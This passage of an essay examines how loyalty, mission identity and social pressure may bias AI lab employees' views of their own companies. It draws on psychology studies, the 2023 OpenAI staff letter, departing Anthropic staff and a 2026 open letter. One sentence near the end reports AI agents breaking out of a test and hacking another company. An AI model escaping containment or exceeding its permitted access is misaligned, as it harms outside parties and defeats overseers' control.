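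Mallinson and Hatemi came closer to ordinary working life in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*. They asked 58 people for their opinion on a local political issue before and after either a 30- to 45-minute face-to-face discussion or reading information that contradicted that opinion. According to Franzen and Mader, 38 per cent changed their opinion after the discussion and 8 per cent after the reading. This looks more like a change of belief, but some people may have changed their minds because they heard good reasons in the discussion.

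### What people do for an employer

Research on identification covers employees in real jobs, but it mostly concerns misconduct. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) studied wrongdoing meant to benefit the employer, such as lying to placate a customer. They predicted that employees who identified strongly with their employer would be more likely to do this. According to *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, a BYU News article from Bingham's university, the researchers surveyed hundreds of workers anonymously and were surprised to find that identification alone was not enough. Identification was associated with misconduct among people who also believed strongly in reciprocity, the idea that employees should do something in return for a company that treats them well. This belief may matter at AI labs, which treat their staff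 very well.

Later research has found a weak link between identification alone and this kind of misconduct. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, 2023) pooled 31 samples with 8,861 participants and estimated a correlation of 0.188, which means that differences in identification account for about 3.5 per cent of the differences in misconduct. The link was no stronger among people who had spent longer at the organisation, which is some evidence against the idea that attachment gets more dangerous over time.

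Much of what people do for their company may also be for themselves. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) pooled existing research and found that misconduct on the organisation's behalf had an average correlation of 0.33 with measures of self-interest, compared with 0.09 for measures of devotion to others or to the employer. An employee who exaggerates how safe a product is may do so out of loyalty to the company or in the hope of a promotion.

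None of this measures whether employees believe their company behaves well. The questionnaire in *The Contagion of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior*, for example, includes an item on whether people would exaggerate the truth about their company's products to help the organisation. An employee can say yes only if she knows she would be exaggerating. If Ruth has persuaded herself that the release was safe, she can praise it and truthfully answer no, so the questionnaire would miss the employees whose beliefs had shifted most.

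*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies in which people who valued fairness more highly relative to loyalty were more willing to report someone's wrongdoing. In a New York Times article about the research, *The Whistle-Blower's Quandary* (2013), the researchers describe asking 74 people to write about a time they had reported unethical behaviour and 61 others to write about a time they had kept quiet. Those who had reported it used ten times as many words related to fairness and justice, while those who had kept quiet used twice as many related to loyalty. People explaining a past decision may choose whichever value makes it look best, but willingness to report also changed when the researchers experimentally varied how much weight people gave to each value.

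That research measures willingness to report, and Dungan (2019) also went on to study decisions to blow the whistle. Both begin with people who already think they have seen something wrong. Someone whose loyalty kept her from recognising it as wrong would have had no story to write, so the research would have missed her. Loyalty can also favour speaking up. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that would-be whistleblowers often weigh one loyalty against another, and that thinking of the larger groups they belong to may make reporting easier. A tester who reports her team may do so for the sake of the wider company, her profession or the public.

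The evidence that loyalty keeps people quiet is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their minds. Private conformity shows that colleagues can change minds, but it happens at least partly because colleagues share information, as they should.

### How much fifty colleagues' agreement is worth

Suppose Ruth tries to set aside her affection for her colleagues and asks how likely it is that fifty able people are all mistaken. Their agreement would be very strong evidence if they had each formed an opinion separately. But they read the same internal summaries and talk to one another, and most people who thought badly of the lab never applied or have since left, so when one of them is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

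Statisticians have a formula for this, which is easiest to follow with estimates of a number. Imagine that each colleague estimates how risky a release is, and that each estimate misses the truth by some error. Averaging n estimates reduces the variance of the error, a measure of how far off the average tends to be. If the errors are unrelated, the variance falls to 1/n of what it is for one person. If they have an average correlation of ρ with one another, it falls only to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The number of independent opinions that would do equally well is therefore:

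effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 50 colleagues with ρ = 0.5, that is 50 divided by 25.5, or about 2.

| Number of colleagues | Effective number if ρ = 0 | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 700 | 700 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many colleagues Ruth asks, which is why 700 people count for hardly more than 50 in the last column. One outsider who is as good a judge as any one of them, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would raise the effective number from about two to about three. Ruth is unlikely to notice how little the extra colleagues add, because she hears the same opinion from many people on many occasions, and each time it seems like fresh confirmation.

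The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured ρ at a lab. ρ must also differ a lot between questions. If ten testers rerun an experiment separately and get the same result, their errors may have little in common. They are more likely to share errors about whether the company is good for the world, because they depend on much the same arguments and news. Agreement is not suspicious in itself, since ρ refers only to shared errors and people also agree when they can all see that something is true.

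People at other labs are not fully independent either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the AI world is very small, with the same few people from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic at the same parties. The formula applies to the labs' critics too, so fifty forum users who have read the same leaked memo and one another's comments on it may also count as about two independent opinions.

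### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following Monday, staff were circulating a letter in which they threatened to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman unless the board resigned and reinstated him. About 500 people had signed according to early reports, and the total soon passed 700 out of roughly 770 employees. Altman was back within days.

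The signers were threatening to leave the company, but they wanted to stay with their colleagues. Many of them posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" that week. In Ruth's terms, they were ready to follow the team to another employer, which suggests loyalty to colleagues more than organisational identification.

They also gave good reasons. In their letter, they complained that the board had jeopardised their work by the way it removed Altman, that it had given no written evidence for its allegations despite many requests, and that it had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with the company's mission. Staff could judge how the board had behaved that weekend without knowing its secrets. Many could also judge Altman's character for themselves because they had worked with him for years, while the directors from outside the company saw much less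 of him. One engineer, who had worked since 2019 on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote during the crisis that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had repeatedly earned their trust. The engineer also felt safe speaking frankly to the leadership.

An employee who cared only about safety could also have signed the letter, because if the staff scattered or went to Microsoft, the same research would continue without a non-profit board in charge of it. A threat to resign works only if many people make it at once, so signing together, like voting to strike, was not a sign of herd behaviour. Ilya Sutskever, who as a board member had helped remove Altman and so knew the board's reasons, also signed.

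The strongest of these arguments concern the board's conduct. They support its resignation better than they support Altman's return, and they have little bearing on whether OpenAI was good for the world. The letter also created part of the danger that a signer might have hoped to avert, since the staff were threatening to move to Microsoft. People who knew Altman well also disagreed about him. Someone replying to the engineer asked whether Geoffrey Irving, who had hired the engineer and had publicly given a much less favourable account of Altman, was wrong or had simply had a different experience.

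Aschenbrenner told Patel that he did not sign "despite pressure to do so", but he didn't say what form the pressure took. By the Monday morning he thought that the board should probably resign because it had lost the employees' trust, but he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. The letter did ask for two new independent directors, so he must have thought this was not enough. He withheld his name even though he agreed with one of the letter's main demands, so signatures are an imperfect guide to employees' opinions.

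OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner the next spring and told employees that he had leaked information. He disputes this. He says that before his dismissal, a company lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the board crisis. Those questions came months too late to have influenced anyone's signature, but some staff may have expected something like them. OpenAI fired him, so he has a reason to remember it as intolerant. However, he also says he turned down close to a million dollars in equity rather than sign an agreement restricting what he could say.

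Because so many staff signed the letter, each signature is weak evidence of what the signer believed. We can't work out from the total how many signers meant it unless we know how hard it was to refuse. As an invented example, suppose that 98 per cent of the staff who wanted Altman back signed, and that 80 per cent of those who didn't want him back also signed, to keep the peace. A supporter would then be only about 1.2 times as likely to sign as a doubter, and about five in six staff would have to be supporters for 95 per cent of all staff to sign. If 94 per cent of the doubters signed, only one in four staff would have to be supporters to reach the same total. Refusing probably also became harder over the weekend, since the first person to sign took a risk but the last few hundred could see that nearly everyone else had signed.

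Employees' financial interests make the letter even harder to interpret. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee with shares to sell had a strong financial reason to want him back, apart from any affection for him or judgement about the board. Microsoft's offer of jobs made threatening to resign less risky, and Altman's allies were also planning a new company, "Phoenix", as a backup. According to Farnam Street, which interviewed Brockman, they designed it at Altman's house the morning after the dismissal.

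Aschenbrenner's case can't help separate these motives. He had no vested shares to sell in November, since his first equity still had not vested months later, but he also disagreed with the letter and may have been less attached to Altman than others were. A better approach would be to survey staff anonymously about the board and compare those who had a great deal to sell with equally long-serving colleagues who had very little. If both groups gave the same answers, the sale probably had little effect on their views. Nobody seems to have run such a survey, and by now the outcome will have changed how people remember that weekend.

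### The inner ring

In a 1944 lecture to students at King's College London, the writer C. S. Lewis described an attachment that comes more from being one of a group of colleagues than from liking them. He said every institution has informal circles, or "inner rings", that don't appear on any organisation chart. Members refer to themselves as "we", and people outside badly want to join. He thought the wish to be inside such a ring and "the terror of being left outside" were among the strongest motives in most people's lives.

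Lewis worried about what people would do to get into the circles. He did not object to the circles themselves, since people who work together have to discuss some things in confidence, and some of them will become friends. He imagined someone being invited to do something slightly wrong, over a drink or a cup of coffee, by a person they had recently got to know and were anxious not to disappoint. It would seem trivial, and the new friend would mention it as something "we" always do. The next request would go a little further. Lewis was lecturing as a moralist and offered no data, so we can't tell from the lecture how common this is.

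Labs have the conditions he described. Their staff see models months before the public does, and many believe those models will change the course of history. Aschenbrenner told Patel that almost nobody sees what is happening in AI and that perhaps only a few hundred people are paying attention. He found this daunting, and he may well be right, but being one of the few hundred is also flattering. Thomas, the Anthropic employee, listed the appeal of being in the know among his own biases.

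The wish to belong to an informed few can affect belief in a way that ordinary friendship doesn't. Membership is worth more if what the group knows is very important and the group is handling it wisely, so an insider has a reason to believe both. She can also answer critics by saying that they know less than she does, which is usually true. That is a fair reply to an outsider who is guessing about a test result, but a poor one to someone who points out that companies racing each other tend to cut corners, since anyone can see that without inside information. Critics have inner circles too, some with access to leaks and private group chats, and a member who starts to think that a lab has behaved well may find that the others stop telling her things.

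Lewis's account also suggests how keeping quiet about a concern could change what a person believes. Suppose Ruth has just started being invited to the meetings where senior staff discuss unreleased models. She puts off asking about the bad test result because it is the sort of question an outsider would ask. After a year of putting it off, she may no longer think it was a good question.

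## Seeing oneself as serving the mission

Suppose a rival lab publishes a way to make AI models much harder to misuse, months before Ruth's lab would have found one. If Ruth mainly identifies with her lab, she will be disappointed that it wasn't first. If her mission identity, her sense of serving the lab's declared purpose, is stronger, she will be pleased that somebody has made AI safer.

Anthropic looks for this attitude when it hires. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it turns away technically gifted people who "aren't oriented towards the public benefit", according to The Indian Express' *Don’t apply to Anthropic if you’re only ‘technically talented’*. Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that even applicants for administrative jobs have a culture interview, and that one applicant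 had to read Amodei's essays beforehand. More than ten current and former employees told the Post that they believed they were on a shared mission to protect humanity.

Ivan Vendrov, who had a junior job at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, remembers the company surprising its staff one evening with a sushi chef. The next day a co-founder wrote to everyone that the meal had made him uncomfortable. He said they were not there to get rich and that he would have preferred rice and beans. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* retells the story from Vendrov's *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), which warns that it is written from memory and covers only his own short time there. The dinner presumably bothered the co-founder because it didn't fit his picture of the people who worked at Anthropic, not because of the bill.

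### When staying ahead looks like altruism

Shaya Zarkesh believes that seeing himself as serving Anthropic's mission distorted his judgement. He joined the company in October 2024, later led a team that built tools for its researchers, and left in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He explained why in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December.

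Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely believed that the world would be better off if the people developing advanced AI understood its dangers and were willing to make large sacrifices to avoid them. An employee who believes her lab is that developer has an unselfish reason to want it ahead of its rivals. Anything that might make the lab lose its lead then looks bad for the world as well as for the company, so it becomes easier to justify relaxing a safety principle to keep up. Zarkesh was disturbed that Anthropic seemed to need such a strong case before it would risk falling behind.

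If Ruth reasons like this, her identification with the mission becomes hard to distinguish from attachment to her lab. When a rival succeeds, she will be sorry for the mission's sake, but she will behave much like a colleague who simply wants to win.

Zarkesh thinks this reasoning helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones, as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. In a comment to the Washington Post, repeated in The Week's *Anthropic*, another former employee said many staff think it "responsible" for the company "to acquire more power" because they believe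 they are building AI for the benefit of all humanity.

Even if a lab really is more careful than its rivals, it does not follow that it should race them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Racing has a cost, because it leaves everyone less time to make their systems safe. It lowers the overall risk only if:

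increase in the lab's chance of leading × difference in risk between rival and lab > risk added by racing

Here is an example with invented numbers. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if Ruth's lab leads. Racing raises the lab's chance of leading from 40 to 60 per cent, but adds one percentage point to the risk no matter which lab leads.

| Risk if the rival leads | Total risk if the lab holds back | Total risk if the lab races | Effect of racing |
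|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 15% | 1 point safer |
| 15% | 13% | 13% | none |
| 12% | 11.2% | 11.8% | 0.6 points more dangerous |

The rival is more dangerous than Ruth's lab in every row, but racing against it makes the world safer only in the top row. If Ruth has spent years helping her lab race and wants to believe she was doing good, she needs the rival's figure, which nobody can measure, to be above 15 per cent.

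Zarkesh describes this incentive. He argues that the more charitable Anthropic becomes towards its competitors, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds, so the company has a reason to stay pessimistic about their intentions, especially those of Altman and OpenAI. Ruth could also protect the conclusion by persuading herself that racing adds hardly any risk, or that it makes a big difference to who leads. Zarkesh also came to doubt Anthropic's view of the added risk. He thinks the company has sped up the race considerably by pushing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who train their own models on the output of stronger ones.

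Staff may also distrust a rival for good reasons. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees say in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei also played a part. The founders held this opinion of OpenAI's leaders before they had a company to justify, so the incentive Zarkesh describes can't explain where the distrust came from. It could explain why the distrust was slow to fade if OpenAI later improved.

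Employees of any lab can argue that their company should stay ahead because it would use power better than whoever replaced it. A participant in an online forum discussion about AI companies thought this argument might be sensible for people whose company really would use its power for good. But the participant worried that people at so many different companies believe this about their own, when they can't all be right.

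### What Zarkesh saw after he left

Zarkesh says it was deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse. That possibility became harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. He was in a position where "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions".

A former Anthropic researcher had begun to question the company's effect on the world while he still worked there. He had even likened its culture to a hive mind, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. But he says he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". In the three months after leaving, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. He now calls his earlier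 attitude to Sam Altman "far too cynical", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

Leaving Anthropic changed the information Zarkesh received as well as what he wanted to be true. At Anthropic, Amodei addresses the whole staff twice a month, in talks jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests", and circulates essays and long memos, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). After he left, Zarkesh met people who worked for competitors. Those conversations might have changed the mind of someone with no altruistic self-image to protect. It would be useful to find an employee who had the same conversations but stayed at Anthropic. If she came to trust OpenAI as much as Zarkesh did, new information would probably account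 for most of the change. Resigning also gave Zarkesh a motive to believe that he was right to leave.

Zarkesh and Amodei disagree about OpenAI's recent publication of its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which labs normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls this a "true olive branch" and criticises Amodei for giving it only a single sentence. But he concedes that OpenAI may expect to benefit if the industry uses that measure to decide how fast each lab can go. Either motive would lead a lab to publish the figures, so how an employee reads the disclosure will depend a great deal on what she already thinks of OpenAI.

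Zarkesh thinks Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He praises its alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation, the precedents it has set for transparency and its efforts to raise awareness of the risks. He also says it has recently made real sacrifices by letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next big training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. The delay counts against his argument to some extent, because it risks letting a competitor get ahead. He still finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect on the world.

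Neither Anthropic nor any current employee seems to have answered the letter in public. Two days after the letter's original date, Nolan published a general statement from a company spokesperson, who said that Anthropic had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful lab can succeed commercially. This bears on Zarkesh's argument because, if Anthropic's example makes its rivals more careful, racing them may have been worthwhile even if it did little to change who leads. But the more the example succeeds, the weaker the case for continuing to race, and staff would have to notice that their success had weakened that case. Zarkesh doubts that the example works at all, since Anthropic has alienated the people it hopes to influence.

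Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned by letter in February 2026. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of interconnected crises and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". He saw this in himself, in society and in the company, where he said people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not describe a decision, an incident or a policy, but he said in a footnote that he had given more detail in two internal documents he was not allowed to share, so he may well have had particular events in mind.

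Some reporters made the letter sound more definite than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) attributed the pressures to the safety team, although Sharma had written about the whole organisation. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* called the warning cryptic but listed AI sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the crises, whereas Sharma had mentioned it as something he was proud to have worked on. Because he still wrote of "our" values as he left, his letter is better evidence that people can keep identifying with a mission after they quit than that Anthropic did anything wrong, for which it is poor evidence.

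### Work as a calling

Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson studied zookeepers, whose mission is less controversial, in *The Call of the Wild* (2009). They interviewed keepers and then surveyed 982 at 157 zoos. Many keepers felt they were born to work with animals. Those with a stronger sense of calling found their work more meaningful and important, were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, and were more likely to see it as a moral duty. Bunderson and Thompson pointed out that managers could take advantage of this.

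However, keepers with a calling also held their zoo to a higher standard than other keepers did, and expected its managers to put the animals first. Like a keeper who cares about animals but has a low opinion of the zoo, Ruth can care about AI safety and have a low opinion of her lab.

The zookeepers were badly paid, which makes it easier to believe they were there for the animals. An engineer at a leading AI lab cannot show her sincerity this way, because her pay would give her good reason to stay even if she did not care about the mission. Vendrov came closer to showing his by resigning before any of his equity had vested. He says he was too preoccupied with other things to think about the equity.

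Bunderson and Thompson asked zookeepers about duty and sacrifice but did not test whether a sense of calling made them misjudge their zoos. Zookeepers can also see whether their animals are healthy, while a lab employee whose calling is to prevent a future catastrophe gets no such feedback.

### Two weapons laboratories

Many weapons scientists thought their work helped prevent the mass killing they knew it could cause. In the late 1980s, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson lived among employees of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. He had been an anti-nuclear activist, and he wrote *Nuclear Rites* (1996) partly to understand how people he had protested against could be at ease with their work.

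Gusterson found liberals and regular churchgoers among the scientists at Livermore, many of whom had chosen the laboratory because it offered interesting problems and good equipment. They came to share a belief that he calls the laboratory's central axiom, that it designed nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them. On this view, a convincing threat of retaliation would deter any attack, so a scientist who made the weapons more reliable was also making peace more secure. Gusterson thought that scientists grew into this belief through years of secrecy, shared work and nuclear tests, which gave them a sense that they had the weapons under control.

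The scientists could have been right that deterrence works. It would explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though luck could also explain it. Gusterson's fieldwork can't settle that question, and an ethnography of one laboratory can't establish how often people's work changes their convictions. It does show that people with ordinary consciences can find dangerous work admirable, not just excusable. Gusterson applied the same analysis to the protesters, arguing that their movement had taught them to fear the weapons much as the laboratory had taught its staff to trust them.

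The physicist Joseph Rotblat described joining the wartime atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. By late 1944 it was apparent that the Germans had abandoned their effort. With his original reason for the work gone, Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory building the bomb, and went back to Britain.

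Almost all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he says the reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others argued that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers. Rotblat adds that these three groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

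Saving American lives is the explanation most like the one Zarkesh gives for Anthropic. When their old justification lapsed, these scientists found a new one for continuing the same work. That doesn't prove they were rationalising, since the war with Japan was real and people should respond to changed circumstances. It would help to know whether they would have joined the project for the new reason. If a physicist would never have left his university to shorten the war with Japan, his existing commitment to the project was probably part of why he stayed.

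Rotblat was writing forty years later about people he had disagreed with, so his proportions may be unreliable. If they are roughly right, only some of the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos did so because they saw themselves as serving the mission. Others would have stayed out of curiosity and ambition even if they had thought the mission was over.

### Committed people who object

Zarkesh's argument suggests that the people who care most about a mission will be the last to admit that it is failing. The psychologist Dominic Packer gives a reason to expect the opposite in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008). According to his normative conflict model, people who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms, but they will challenge a norm they think is harming the group, and they accept the discomfort of dissent because they care what happens to it. People who identify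 weakly with the group are more likely to keep quiet or drift away when they see the same problem.

Packer and Alison Chasteen tested the model in experiments published in 2010. Strongly identified members were more willing to voice disagreement with a norm when they thought about its harm to the group than when they thought about its harm to individuals. The findings on zookeepers are also consistent with the model, since those with a calling demanded more of their zoos.

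Vendrov cared about the mission but objected to the company's strategy. Within weeks of arriving, he suspected that the company was concentrating on commercial uses, such as automating customer support, which would bring in money for bigger models and further research. NDTV quotes him as saying, "My gut says we're not doing what matters". He could not win any of the arguments, and he told himself to work harder and find stronger evidence. After months of failing to convince his colleagues, he resigned in April 2023. His colleagues may have won the arguments because they were right, or because they had been defending the strategy for longer than he had been doubting it. Jacob Coxon, who addressed protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters after he resigned, is a more public example of someone who took the dangers of AI seriously and turned against his employer.

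Packer's model applies once someone has noticed that the group is going wrong. Identifying with the mission may make that person slower to notice. Suppose Ruth has explained away a bad test result because she cannot bear to think that her work is making AI more dangerous. She sees no conflict between what the lab is doing and what it should do, so she has nothing to object to. If a second result is too bad to explain away, she may complain more loudly than anyone. Zarkesh and Packer can therefore both be right. If committed staff don't object to an obvious breach of their lab's principles, that is some evidence that they know of a good explanation. Their silence on whether the company should exist is much weaker evidence, because they could easily have failed to see a problem there.

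The model also concerns attachment to a group, and a lab employee may belong to more than one. An employee devoted to the company may fight to change it. One devoted mainly to preventing catastrophe can leave and pursue that aim elsewhere, as Vendrov might have done if he had thought another employer was doing what mattered. If such employees left, outsiders who hear only from the people who remain would hear less dissent over the years, even if nobody at the company had changed their mind.

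### Staff with no strong view

All this assumes that lab employees care about the mission, which an OpenAI employee disputed in the same forum discussion about how responsible people can work for companies that behave irresponsibly. "For most people in the world, their job is just a job," the employee wrote, doubting that the average Amazon worker has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. In the employee's view, people care about their pay, their families, enjoyable work and pleasant colleagues, and don't need a taboo to stop them from arguing about human extinction at work. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year that the employee had been there, and new staff from Google or Amazon brought those companies' cultures with them.

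Someone replied that OpenAI did not begin this way. If people who worry about extinction refuse to apply, and those already there feel sidelined and leave, the company is partly responsible for the remaining staff's indifference. The OpenAI employee had said that such people often either refuse to join or leave because of stress. The two disagree about how the workforce came to be like this, but on either account many current employees would have little stake in seeing themselves as serving the mission.

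Anthropic tries harder to select for commitment to the mission, but its staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026, so more than four in five had been there for less than two years. In August, Axios reported that Amodei was worried about people joining for the wrong reasons and that interviewers asked applicants a blunt question about money. Applicants who know that the company rejects people with the wrong motives have good reason to profess the right ones, so employees who talk constantly about the mission may care about it less than they seem to.

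Some indifferent staff may also be protecting themselves, by not thinking about what they are helping to build. But if devotion to the mission and indifference to it both count as signs of motivated reasoning, no employee could provide evidence against the theory. Another participant in the discussion similarly warned that people looking for hidden pressures in companies can always suppose that the real mechanism is more indirect than the one they failed to find, and that if they keep doing so they will end up on a witch hunt.

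The employees whose reasoning outsiders can examine are also unusual. Zarkesh, Sharma, Vendrov and Carlsmith all cared enough about the purpose of their work to publish essays about it. An engineer who likes her team, enjoys the technical problems and rarely thinks about the fate of humanity is unlikely to write one. Her opinion of the lab should be less affected by this bias, but she may have given much less thought to whether the lab does good.

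## Standing among AI safety researchers outside the lab

Employees who publish essays about their lab usually know that the safety community will read them. That community's respect for an employee's judgement and motives can matter to her as much as her reputation at work.

A lab employee may have friends at AI safety non-profits and want to keep those friendships. If she leaves the lab, she may also want to work for one of those non-profits. People move the other way too, as Carlsmith did when he went from a funder to Anthropic. People at these organizations also decide whom to invite to workshops and whose research to take seriously, and if they think of her as a spokesperson for her company, she will struggle to persuade them of anything about it. Nobody seems to have measured how many employees care about this. Safety researchers probably care a good deal, but engineers who came from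 Amazon and have never read the AI safety forums probably don't.

Outsiders also have friendships to protect. One critic of Anthropic recalled asking several of its employees, over drinks, about an early investor's belief that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The group agreed that this was odd and moved on, and the critic later regretted not pursuing it.

Some people in the AI safety community think that joining a careful lab is one of the best ways to prevent a catastrophe, while others want anyone who makes AI more capable to stop. If Ruth's friends outside the lab admire her job, she has a reason to keep believing that the lab does good. If they disapprove of it, she has a reason to dwell on her doubts. Or she may get so tired of hostile comments that she stops caring what the community thinks, and then only her colleagues' opinions would matter to her.

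### Known and unknown audiences

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify one's views to someone. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability can either reduce or amplify cognitive biases (cited in Hall, 2015). The effect depends largely on whether people know what their audience thinks.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested this with 325 people, who gave their opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action, a nuclear freeze and university tuition. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend them to another participant, and were told that this person was liberal, that they were conservative, or nothing about their views. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after committing to a position, and the researchers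 scored these notes for complexity. Someone who called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't understand why anyone disagreed got the lowest score, while weighing disgust at the worst crimes against the danger of executing an innocent person earned a higher one.

The results supported three predictions. People who knew the audience's views shifted their own towards them. People who didn't know those views thought in more complex ways, as they would if they were trying to anticipate objections. People who had already committed themselves to a position spent most of their effort justifying it.

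Participants may have shifted only their stated views towards those of a known audience, because they knew that their partner would see their ratings. The notes are better evidence of how they were thinking, since the researchers had promised to keep the notes confidential.

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. In his view, people become more self-critical only if they respect the audience, don't know its views and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment consistent with this, in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate.

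Suppose Ruth writes two accounts of her lab's release, one for her colleagues and one for a forum whose users think that labs are reckless. She tells her colleagues about the long hours and the many tests that the model passed, but she opens the forum account with the bad result and says how much it troubled her. She knows what both audiences want to hear, so Tetlock's theory predicts that she will shift towards each audience's views when she writes for it. Her friend would learn more facts by reading both accounts, but he couldn't find her real opinion by averaging them.

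A lab employee might benefit more from a forum whose users disagree with one another, because she would have to prepare for objections from both sides. But she could avoid that effort by taking a position so moderate that nobody would object, a possibility Tetlock and colleagues recognised. If she has already told everyone why she joined the lab, she may just defend that choice to whoever is reading.

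### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, employees of several labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

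*Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the first day's list of signatories, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes estimates based on a slightly later count and staff numbers from LinkedIn: about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because it seems to include signatories from other parts of Google.

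The letter shows that many lab employees will publicly ask for the means to slow their own industry. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would contradict their employer. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development almost two months earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The day after the letter came out, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and by then both companies had endorsed it. Even if the first signatories didn't know these endorsements were coming, those at Anthropic were agreeing with their company's published position and their chief executive.

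Coxon also signed on the first day. He resigned in protest within two months, but nothing about his signature in July distinguished it from Amodei's.

If, to take an invented example, 10 per cent of the employees who would openly contradict their lab signed the letter, and 8 per cent of those who never would also signed, the likelihood ratio would be 1.25. An outsider who thought an employee equally likely to belong to either group should then raise the probability that she would contradict her lab only from 50 to about 56 per cent on seeing her signature. A missing signature is no more informative. Nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by that evening, and many may just have been busy.

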